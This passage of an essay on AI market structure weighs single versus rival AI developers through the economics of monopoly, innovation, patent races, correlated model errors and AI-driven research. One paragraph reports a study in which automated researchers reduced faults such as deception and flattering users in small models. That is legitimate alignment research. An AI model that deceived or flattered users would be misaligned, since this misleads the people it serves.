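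Rivalry between states could also lead to war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of conflict between great powers and of losing control of the technology. They also expect the race to undermine liberal democracy. Merging each country's developers into a national project would not remove these risks, because the countries could still race each other. Katzke and Futerman propose international cooperation, and think each state would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

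### A single project under public control

Some people who fear private power over AI prefer state ownership to spreading that power among more firms. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state ownership and describes calls for it as a regular feature of technological revolutions.

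Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more detailed argument for public control, assuming that the first project to build AGI quickly becomes powerful enough to govern the world. Companies did not design their boards to exercise political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Democratic governments have at least had practice in limiting their leaders. The note therefore favours a project run by several democracies, so that if one government became authoritarian the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, and members would have to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years. These are tentative suggestions for one scenario, and the note does not claim they would be best overall.

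The note also contains a point in favour of private developers. A company starts with far less force than its government, which can watch it and take it over if it becomes too powerful. A government project has no such authority above it. The law can bind the project only while someone outside it can enforce the law, and a project with superintelligence might be stronger than any court or legislature.

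Sharing control of a single AI developer among several governments is a partial answer, because it keeps several centres of power. It would work only if each government could still stop the developer, for instance by withholding parts that chipmakers need. Otherwise the developer could ignore that government's vote.

Forethought's earlier comparison suggests two arrangements between one developer and many. A central project could be limited to training and safety-testing the basic models, while private companies adapt and sell them. Or several developers could keep training their own models but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. The second arrangement would leave more organisations with the skill to notice if the central body abused its position.

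## Whether rivalry or monopoly produces more innovation

Keeping several independent firms as a check on power would slow innovation if one large, secure firm were better at inventing things. In the earlier example, monopoly reduced the welfare from a product by a quarter. If monopoly also raised the growth of that welfare from 2% to 3% a year, welfare would catch up with its level under competition in about 30 years. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether monopolies innovate more, and most of the evidence now suggests an industry with a few rivals innovates more than one with none.

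### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), thought economists paid too much attention to firms that sell the same thing in the same way and undercut each other's prices. He argued that the competition that mattered came from new products, new technologies and new kinds of organisation, which threatened existing firms' survival. For example, a small shop had less to fear from another small shop than from a supermarket. He called this process creative destruction.

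Schumpeter argued that perfect competition would prevent much innovation. If rivals could copy a new product the moment it appeared, nobody would recover the cost of developing it. Patents, secrecy and temporarily high prices give an innovator time to recover that cost, and Schumpeter compared them to the brakes that let people drive cars faster. He also thought large firms could raise money more easily and put more of an industry under its ablest managers.

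One of Schumpeter's examples was the Aluminum Company of America, the only seller of its basic product. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of aluminium fell by about 91% relative to other prices, and output rose from 30 tonnes to 103,400. Schumpeter pointed out that critics of this "monopoly" had to assume that many small firms would have done about as well, but he had no way to show that they would have done worse.

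The firms Schumpeter defended could still be challenged. He thought that firms that nobody could challenge rarely lasted without government protection, and that the threat of new products kept even a lone seller alert. He also accepted that cartels covering the whole economy might "sabotage all progress".

### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow's *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared the value of an invention in a competitive industry with its value to a monopolist protected from entry. In the market from the earlier example, where demand is P = 10 − Q, suppose an invention cuts the unit cost from 2 to 1.

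If the industry is competitive, the price is 2 and firms sell 8 units. An inventor with a patent can charge them a royalty of 1 per unit, because their cost per unit, including the royalty, is then no higher than with the old method. The price stays at 2 and the inventor earns 8.

A secure monopolist already earns 16 by selling 4 units at a price of 6. With the invention, its best price is 5.5, at which it sells 4.5 units and earns 4.5 on each, for a total of 20.25. It gains only 4.25, because most of its new profit replaces profit it had before. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the research cost 6, an inventor in the competitive industry would go ahead, but the monopolist would not.

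Arrow proved that a monopolist gains less from a cost saving of any size than an inventor in a competitive industry does. But even that inventor has slightly too little incentive. If every firm could use the invention for free, the price would fall to 1 and total welfare would rise from 32 to 40.5, so a planner who counted everyone's gains would spend up to 8.5 on the research. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not depend on profit, should pay for some research.

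His ranking depends on the patent. If rivals can copy the invention at once, the price falls to 1 and the inventor earns nothing, while the secure monopolist still gains 4.25. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys many such models and finds that competition generally gives the stronger incentive when innovators have exclusive rights, and monopoly does when they lack them.

*Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can also reverse for new products. When a new product doesn't make the old one obsolete, a monopolist can sell both and set their prices together, but a newcomer has to compete against the old one.

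Arrow and Schumpeter disagree less than they are reputed to, because they meant different things by monopoly. Arrow meant a firm that no one can challenge, and counted a temporary monopoly open to new inventors as closer to competition. The large firms Schumpeter described usually could be challenged. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that the two views fit together. A firm has a strong reason to innovate if doing so would win or protect profitable sales, and if it could keep enough of the benefit before others copied the innovation.

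### When a monopolist could lose its market

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that faces a possible entrant. Such a monopolist may value an invention more than the entrant does, because it has a monopoly to protect (Griffith and Van Reenen 2021, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*).

Suppose the entrant patents the method that cuts the unit cost to 1, while the monopolist can still produce only at 2. The entrant charges just under 2, takes the whole market of 8 units and earns about 8. The monopolist earns nothing. If the monopolist gets the patent first, it keeps its market and earns 20.25. So the monopolist would pay up to 20.25 for the invention, while the entrant would pay at most 8.

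| Who might get the invention | Profit with it | Profit without it | Value of the invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor in a competitive industry, with a patent | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The same inventor, if rivals copy at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure monopolist | 20.25 | 16 | 4.25 |
| Entrant challenging a monopolist | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Monopolist that would lose its market to the entrant | 20.25 | 0 | 20.25 |

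The last row shows only that a threatened monopolist has a strong reason to get the patent, though people sometimes take it as support for monopoly. The monopolist outbids the entrant even though the country would be better off if the entrant won. Customers would then pay 2 instead of 5.5, and total welfare would be 40 instead of about 30.

Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that in Gilbert and Newbery's account, a monopolist may patent a technology and then neither use nor license it, as long as the patent costs less than the profit it protects. However, an entrant that expects the monopolist to buy its patent has more reason to invent. In the example, the monopolist and the entrant could agree on any price for the patent between 8 and 20.25.

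Two conditions weaken the monopolist's motive to buy out the threat, and the first is that the improvement is very large. Suppose the old method costs 8 a unit and the new one costs 4. A firm with the new method would charge 7, which is below the old method's cost, and earn 3 on each of 3 units, or 9 in total. The invention is then worth 9 to both the entrant and the threatened monopolist, so the monopolist no longer has a reason to bid more than the entrant. If highly capable AI makes improvements of this size common, pre-emption will matter less.

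The outcome also depends on whether luck plays a part in discovery. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, in models where the results of research are certain, a firm with a tiny lead can keep its rival out of the race. If discovery is partly a matter of chance, the rival keeps trying. It may also try harder than the monopolist, because it earns nothing until it succeeds, whereas the monopolist keeps earning its existing profits until one of them does.

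### Why the amount of competition might matter

Arrow compared two extremes, but most industries lie between them. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues proposed in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Competition affects the two cases differently. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10 and the firm behind it earns nothing, while level firms earn 5 each if they compete mildly and 1 each if they compete fiercely.

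| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to a level firm from moving ahead | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Gain to a laggard from catching up | 5 − 0 = 5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Fierce competition gives firms with similar technology a strong reason to innovate, because a firm that pulls ahead can escape the competition. But it discourages firms that are behind, because catching up only gets them a share of a market where profits are low.

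The overall effect of competition depends on how many industries are level, meaning that their firms have equally advanced technology. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to try to get ahead, so most industries stay level and a bit more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon gets ahead, and the laggard then has little reason to catch up. Most industries end up with a leader and a discouraged laggard, and still more competition reduces innovation further. The leader does not innovate either, because the model assumes that if it did, the laggard would automatically learn its previous technology and remain only one step behind.

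Aghion and colleagues tested this idea on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition by profit as a share of sales, after allowing for the cost of capital, and treated industries with lower profit shares as more competitive. Averaging by industry and year gave them 354 observations.

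Innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the typical level in the data. The preferred equation implies about 36% fewer citation-weighted patents at a margin of 10% than at the peak, and about 31% fewer at 1%. The curve was steeper in industries where firms were closer in technology, as the model predicts.

Low profits might result from innovation rather than cause it. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. They also found one when they measured innovation by research spending, but so few firms reported their spending that the result was not statistically significant.

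### How well the curve has held up

The original study fitted a quadratic curve to its data. A quadratic that rises and slows down must eventually fall, even if the true relationship levels off. The statistician Andrew Gelman worried that this had produced the study's result, so in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025) he fitted a curve to the same data that could level off instead. He still found a probability above 99% that innovation first rises with competition and then falls.

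He still did not accept the paper's broader claims. He doubted that patents measure innovation well and questioned how the researchers had selected their data. The fitted curves also explained very little of the variation in patenting, and their shape depended heavily on assuming the same curve for all industries. So although the upside-down U is a real pattern in these data, it would be a poor guide to how many firms a particular industry should have.

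Research on other countries is divided. Griffith and Van Reenen list studies that support the curve in South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and others that question it in Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found that innovation rose with competition, while Aamir Hashmi found that it fell with competition in the United States. Hashmi suggested that British rivals might be more evenly matched than American ones. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the curve has held up reasonably well, and that on average competition increases innovation more than it reduces it.

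### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, Western imports from China grew enormously, and some Western industries faced far more new competition than others. This difference gave economists something closer to an experiment on how competition affects innovation.

Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen found that firms in 12 European countries that faced more Chinese competition cut jobs but took out more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. Most of the job losses were in low-technology firms, so workers and sales also shifted towards the more innovative ones. They found the same pattern when they looked only at competition that arose because China's entry into the World Trade Organization ended import quotas.

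David Autor and colleagues found the opposite in the United States, where Chinese competition reduced firms' patents. The studies' different statistical methods do not explain the disagreement, because Bloom and other colleagues still found that Chinese competition increased innovation when they applied Autor's method to the European data.

Both groups suggest that the upside-down U could explain why their results differ. European markets were less competitive in the 1990s, so more competition would have moved them towards the peak, while American markets may already have been past it. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and an upside-down U can fit either finding unless someone first measures where each country's markets are on the curve.

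### Antitrust cases, cartels and mergers

In 1956 the American government settled an antitrust case against AT&T. The company kept its telephone monopoly but had to license its existing patents to other firms, mostly for free. Griffith and Van Reenen, who describe the case as the later break-up of AT&T, report that Martin Watzinger and colleagues found a substantial increase in innovation afterwards. Since AT&T remained a monopoly in 1956, the case is better evidence that sharing knowledge increases innovation than that having more rivals in the same market does.

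By contrast, Hyo Kang's study of all prosecuted American cartels found that firms innovated more while the cartel was operating than after it ended. Kang argues that the cartel's profits gave them money for research, which is close to Schumpeter's argument.

Regulators often worry that mergers will reduce innovation. Gilbert counts 109 mergers that American authorities challenged between 2000 and 2003, and they cited harm to innovation in 41 of them. The clearest harm comes from what Colleen Cunningham and colleagues call killer acquisitions. They found cases in the drug industry in which an established company bought a smaller one in order to stop work on a drug that threatened its own.

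Shapiro discusses a harder case, the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, which were the only two companies developing a particular kind of treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission decided not to challenge the merger, and its chairman noted that research had found no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro agrees that there is no simple general link, but argues that regulators should presume harm when the only two firms working on something merge. The companies could rebut the presumption by showing that the merger would make them better at research or let them keep more of the benefits of their research.

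### Studies of single industries

Some economists build a detailed model of one industry, fit it to the industry's history and use it to estimate what would have happened with more or fewer firms. The estimates are only as reliable as the models, but they address the question directly.

Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon studied the market for personal computer processors, which Intel led with AMD as its main rival. They estimated that Intel would have innovated about 4% more if AMD had not existed. Customers were still better off with AMD in the market because prices were lower.

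The result depends on chips lasting for years. Once most people own a computer, even a monopolist has to offer something better to sell them another, so it competes with its own old products. This pressure would be weaker for an AI developer that charges per use, because its customers keep paying for the old model until they get a new one.

Mitsuru Igami's study of the hard disk industry from 1981 to 1998 provides evidence in favour of competition. Established firms had lower costs than newcomers and a reason to pre-empt them, but they still innovated less because they did not want to take sales from their own products. This reluctance is Arrow's replacement effect, and it outweighed the incentive to pre-empt that Gilbert and Newbery described.

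Igami and Kosuke Uetake then studied the years from 1996 to 2016, when mergers reduced the industry to three global producers. They estimated that total innovation rises when a second firm joins a monopolist and rises again when a third enters. Beyond three firms, the effect was unclear and varied widely. They concluded that regulators were roughly right to resist mergers that would leave fewer than three firms.

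### Where the evidence agrees

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that moving away from monopoly generally increases an industry's total innovation, but that the gains flatten out as more firms enter. Nobody has established whether, or at what point, further competition starts to reduce innovation.

Total innovation in an industry can rise even when established firms innovate less. Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck found this in the car industry, where existing producers innovated less after a new one entered, but the industry as a whole innovated more. Looking only at the leading firm can therefore make competition seem harmful when it is not.

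In earlier work on British companies, Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell found that competitive industries produced more innovations, and that within an industry, the firms with the largest market shares produced more than their smaller rivals. Innovations also raised the stock-market value of these large firms by more, as one would expect if they were protecting a strong position. Schumpeter was right that big firms do much of the innovating, but it doesn't follow that an industry would innovate more if one of them took it over.

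Griffith and Van Reenen each helped write some of the research they survey, including the work on the upside-down U and on Chinese imports, so their judgement is not entirely independent. Gilbert's earlier survey reaches a similar view. He finds modest support for the idea that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods because they can apply each saving to more units. He finds little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, but some evidence that competition does.

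### What would change if AI did the research

This evidence comes from human-run firms with limited money and staff for research. Highly capable AI would weaken some of the reasons for the results but not others.

Competition works partly by making managers fear bankruptcy, which gives them a reason to look for improvements even though shareholders cannot fully observe how hard they work. The economist John Hicks joked that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Debt may have a similar effect to competition. A 2002 draft of the upside-down U paper, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues' *Competition and Innovation*, predicted that pressure from debt could increase innovation, especially where competition was weak. An AI manager that reliably followed instructions would not need either kind of pressure, because the owner could tell it to keep looking for improvements, though the owner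 might not want to push for them either.

Some arguments for large firms depend on research being expensive. One is Schumpeter's point about finance, though Shapiro thinks it has much less force now that venture capitalists fund small firms. Another is Arrow's observation that a large company can insure itself against failure by running many projects at once. A small firm that could cheaply hire AI to do its research would need neither a monopolist's profits nor a large company's range of projects. But training the most advanced AI models still takes more money than most firms can raise, so these arguments remain stronger for AI developers than for the businesses that use their products.

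To explain the European findings on China, Bloom and colleagues suggest that when Chinese competition made a firm's old products unprofitable, its skilled workers became available to develop new ones. This depends on skilled workers being scarce, so competition would not have the same effect on a firm that could run as many AI researchers as it wanted.

The replacement effect comes from prices and costs, not human weakness, so an AI instructed to maximise a secure monopolist's profit would arrive at the same figures of 8 and 4.25. A threatened monopolist would still gain by buying inventions to keep them from others, and AI could help it spot the start-ups most likely to become rivals. Quick copying would still discourage invention, and might do so more if AI made copying easier. These incentives would disappear only if the owner stopped pursuing profit, as a public planner might.

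Cheap research would make the difference in incentives matter less for any one invention. If the research in the example cost 1 instead of 6, both the competitive inventor and the secure monopolist would go ahead. The difference would still matter for more ambitious projects whose costs fell between what the two stood to gain. But cheap research would not stop the monopolist from charging far more than its costs.

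The motive to escape a close rival would also remain, and it should be especially strong among AI developers because the leading ones are only months apart. In most industries that would be a good reason to preserve competition, but among AI developers it also speeds up the race that Gan models. Customers would get better products sooner, and the shared hazard would be greater.

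## Whether one organisation's AI researchers can replace rival firms

A developer that runs thousands of copies of an AI researcher could try as many ideas as a whole industry of human laboratories. It could also avoid the duplicate work that competing firms often pay for. If rival firms still contribute to discovery, they must contribute something beyond extra attempts.

### Wasted work in patent races

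In 1979 the economist Glenn Loury modelled firms racing for a patent. Each firm pays for its research at the start, and spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but only the first to succeed gets the patent. Loury found that too many firms may enter, and that each spends more than is best for society because it counts the patent's whole value as a gain, even if a rival would have made the same discovery a month later. A year later Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that an industry can spend too much on research in total while each firm achieves too little, since the firms repeat one another's work.

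Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to society and its inventor receives all of that. Each attempt costs 10 and has a 20% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. If several firms succeed, one of them, chosen at random, gets the full 100.

| Attempts | Chance of discovery | Expected value minus total cost | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 19.0 | 4.8 |
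| 5 | 67% | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 83% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 87% | −3.4 | −0.4 |

An organisation that controlled all the research would stop at four attempts, because a fifth would add only about 8 in expected value. Separate firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit, so eight of them try. The last four attempts together cost 40 and add 24 in expected value.

Cheap AI research would increase the waste. If an attempt cost 1, a single organisation would make 14 attempts and expect a surplus of about 82. With free entry, about a hundred firms would try, and together they would spend nearly the full value of the discovery searching for it.

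Rival firms can produce a larger surplus for society than a single organisation when the inventor keeps less of a discovery's value. If the prize is only 60, a single organisation makes one attempt, because a second would bring in just 9.6, less than it would cost. Two rival firms would enter, and society's surplus would be 16 instead of 10. So a sole developer does best for total surplus when it captures most of the value of its discoveries, which is also when its customers gain least.

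### Independent attempts and copies

Some duplication is useful. Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that when nobody can tell which of several designs will work, and the early stages are cheap, it is worth starting several and dropping the weaker ones as results come in. His argument applies to a single buyer, such as an air force ordering a new aircraft, so it requires different approaches but not rival firms.

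If each approach has a 0.2 probability of success, the probability that at least one of five independent approaches works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. If all five share a blind spot that makes them succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 0.2.

Copies of one model probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that 40% of problems are in a model's blind spot, where every copy fails, and that each copy has an independent one-in-three chance of solving any other problem. A single copy then solves 20% of all problems on average.

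| Researchers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| One copy | 20% |
| Five copies | 52% |
| A thousand copies | 60% |
| A thousand copies at each of two developers with the same blind spot | 60% |
| A thousand copies at each of two developers with unrelated blind spots | 84% |

Ten copies reach 59%, and the other 990 add about one point. A second developer could add 24 points or nothing, depending on how its model differs from the first.

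Competition in the wider economy is a poor substitute for competition between AI developers. A hundred drug companies that rent the same model share its blind spots, except where their own staff and private data lead them in a different direction.

### How alike different models are

Rival developers train on much of the same text, read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their models may not be very independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

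In 2025, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a range of AI models. Answers from different models resembled each other much more than answers from different people did.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. One of their measures is how distinct a proposal is from similar proposals by the same model in its problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A score of 100% would mean no overlap.

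The table gives scores for research on machine learning systems. In the last column, each copy of the model received a topic and could look up what other copies had proposed.

| | Free choice | Assigned topics and access to others' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 83% |
| K2 Horizon | 49% | 85% |
| Human papers | 85% | |

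Without direction, copies of a model mostly repeat each other, but a central organisation can recover much of the variety by assigning them different topics. Letting the copies see each other's proposals did not make them all pursue the same idea. With topics alone, Qwen scored 74%.

This result is more favourable to a sole developer than the studies of errors are, with some reservations. Zhong and colleagues drew the topics from existing literature and assigned common ones more often, so the list could not include a direction that nobody had yet written about. The models' proposals also addressed the same problems as human work far more often than they used the same approaches. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals barely increased the overlap with human work, which levelled off well below the overlap between one human paper and another.

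Where the AI proposals differed from people's papers, they generally do not seem to have been good ideas that people had missed. Eleven reviewers, who did not know which documents came from AI, rated the expected success of 192 proposals and papers on a scale of 0 to 100. The human papers averaged 71 and the AI proposals 50. AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, averaging 47. However, none of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, so these scores probably understate what a leading developer's own AI researchers could do.

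Different models may also neglect the same kinds of work. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, and asked what to do next. When the models departed from the human authors' plans, they repeatedly favoured scaling up or generalising the existing work. If several developers let such models set their research agendas, adding more developers would do little to advance the directions that all the models neglect.

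### How much research AI does now

A sole developer can replace rivals' researchers only if its AI can do their work, and AI already does a large part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that longer tasks still needed people, who had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

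Making faster progress is different from completing tasks, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tried to measure it at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

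If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI does not make grow faster. Better software has to make up the difference, so it must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better software in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to

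√(labour × computing power).

With the same computing power, labour must then be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation relies on a simple formula and an uncertain estimate from METR. Still, it suggests that AI researchers already do more for Anthropic than any realistic amount of hiring could.

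The same formula limits what thousands of copies can achieve. A hundred times as much AI labour, with no more computing power for experiments, makes software progress only ten times as fast. Merging two equal developers doubles both labour and computing power, so the merged developer progresses twice as fast as either did alone. If their work did not overlap, this is no more than the two achieved separately. The merged developer gains only by removing overlap, and loses if the two had different blind spots.

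AI developers keep their methods secret, so it is hard to know how much of their work overlaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic did this because it thought the details might help its competitors move faster. Such secrecy forces rivals to repeat work, but it also stops them from all copying the same idea.

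Outsiders can see what AI research achieves in mathematics because developers publish the proofs. In 2026, OpenAI announced new results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In November, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which had been open for over 150 years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, attributes the proof to Anthropic's model Claude and mentions that it is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The year's results in mathematics thus came from at least two developers' models. This doesn't show that mathematics needed both developers, because nobody knows whether OpenAI's models would have proved the Riemann hypothesis soon afterwards.

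Mathematics also suits a single organisation unusually well. Mathematicians had already identified the important problems, and a computer can check the proofs. A developer can run thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes, without judging in advance which are promising.

### Choosing which ideas to test

In most research, testing an idea uses scarce computing power or laboratory time, so researchers have to choose which ideas to test. Suppose a developer has two proposals, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. If it picks the better one 77% of the time, its chance of success is about 25%. If it picks correctly 60% of the time, its chance is 22%, only slightly above the 20% from tossing a coin. Testing both would raise the chance to 37% but take twice the computing power or laboratory time.

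*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, picked that proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

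Baig and colleagues found that skill at other work did not guarantee good judgement. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at carrying out practical tasks on their own. The test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the test cannot reliably rank one model above another.

TASTE measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Baig and colleagues needed the discussions partly because the researchers' estimated agreement beforehand was only 53%. A human committee at a sole developer would therefore also reject many good ideas.

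Models do better when the problem is fixed and success is measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers try to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattering users, and measured each fault with public tests. The AI researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. Starting from the people's ideas did not help the AI researchers. *TasteVal* (2026) likewise found that the best model outperformed experts at designing experiments for a given problem.

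Choosing the problem seems harder. Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with a leading political scientist in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Models also have trouble rejecting bad ideas. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge whether research proposals were sound before anyone spent money on them, and Zhong and colleagues cite the result as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

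A central organisation with good AI researchers could therefore excel at solving problems that someone has already defined and still be poor at deciding what to work on. Having several developers would partly make up for this, because one could pursue an idea that another had rejected. If each developer wrongly rejects a good idea 40% of the time, three developers who judge independently would all reject it only 6% of the time. If all three rely on models with the same preferences, the figure stays at 40%.

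This argument for rivals would weaken if AI's judgement improved, which could happen quickly. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people's judgement. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

### Whether a sole developer would want the results

Even an organisation with perfect judgement about which ideas would work might choose not to develop some of them. Suppose a sole developer charges for every use of its model, and its AI researchers find a way to run an equally good model on a customer's own phone. Releasing that model would replace profits the developer already earns, so it may prefer to shelve the idea. A rival with no such profits to lose would have good reason to go ahead. More AI researchers would only help the sole developer find such ideas sooner, and perhaps patent them before anyone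 else could.

Using AI researchers may also remove one way for shelved ideas to be developed. An engineer whose employer shelves her idea can resign and start a company to pursue it, but an AI researcher that follows instructions does not leave, and the developer owns both the researcher and the idea.

A single developer can have a stronger incentive to do safety research than competing developers, because in Gan's model each competitor takes account of only part of the hazard they share. Rivals are therefore most useful for developing ideas that threaten an existing product, and less useful for developing ideas that protect everyone.

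Outsiders could pursue the neglected ideas if the sole developer rented them its AI researchers. But the developer could refuse anyone building a substitute for its product, and it might see what its customers were trying to do, because the work would run on its computers. A government funding such research would face the same difficulty, because it would have to rent the AI researchers from the company whose product the research threatened.

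## Whether competition among AI developers can last

The choice between one AI developer and several matters only if several can stay in business. Training a leading model costs an enormous amount, while using it to answer one more question costs very little. Railways and electricity grids have a similar cost structure, and they have often ended up with a single supplier in each place. If the same happens in AI, a government that wants rival developers may have to pay to keep them in business, or decide how to control the one that remains.

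### How many developers a market can support

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything customers want more cheaply than two or more firms could. In the earlier example, demand is P = 10 − Q and each unit costs 2. If a firm must also pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything, as an AI developer must pay to train its model, two firms would pay that cost twice to produce the same output. A single firm would therefore always produce it more cheaply.

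Two firms may still survive. Suppose each decides how much to sell, and the price then adjusts until customers buy it all. If one firm sells 8/3 units, the other earns the most by selling 8/3 units too. The price is then about 4.67, and each firm earns 8/3 on each unit, or about 7.1 in total, before its fixed cost.

| Firms | Price | Each firm's profit before fixed cost | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
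| 1 | 6.00 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 18.0 |

If the fixed cost is 10, a lone firm makes a profit of 6, but two firms would each lose 2.9, so the market can support only one. If the fixed cost is 5, two firms make 2.1 each, and a third stays out because it would earn only 4 before paying the fixed cost. Total welfare is slightly lower with two firms than with one, because the second firm spends 5 to enter and adds only 4.4 in benefits. Consumers are still 6.2 better off with two firms.

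A bigger market can support more firms. With twice as many customers, two firms would earn 14.2 each, enough to cover a fixed cost of 10. The number of firms that survive also depends on how they compete. If they sell identical products and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 2, which is good for customers but hard to sustain because neither firm recovers any of its fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought competition between AI developers was close to this, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

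### What favours a single developer

Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for the most advanced models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took about $130 million of computing power, and at that rate of growth a leading model in 2026 would take nearly $4 billion. As this fixed cost rises, a market of a given size supports fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it or the cost would grow faster. One model can write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a developer can spread its training cost over many industries.

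Chips and data centres come from very few suppliers. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main kind of AI chip in 2023, and three companies had 74% of cloud computing. A chip maker is in a stronger position with many customers than with one, so this concentration does not in itself favour a single developer. The danger to competition is greater when a supplier also has a stake in a developer, because it can offer that developer better terms. Google is both supplier and developer, with its own chips, cloud service and models, and it can promote the models in its search engine and office suite.

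Users may help the leader stay ahead by supplying data. The developer of a popular model collects more examples of what people want, which help it improve the model and attract more users. *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (Crane, 2024) compares this with internet search, where Microsoft's Bing has struggled to catch up with Google despite Microsoft's wealth. However, the economist Joshua Gans has shown that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. Tucker thinks the returns to data do generally fall in this way.

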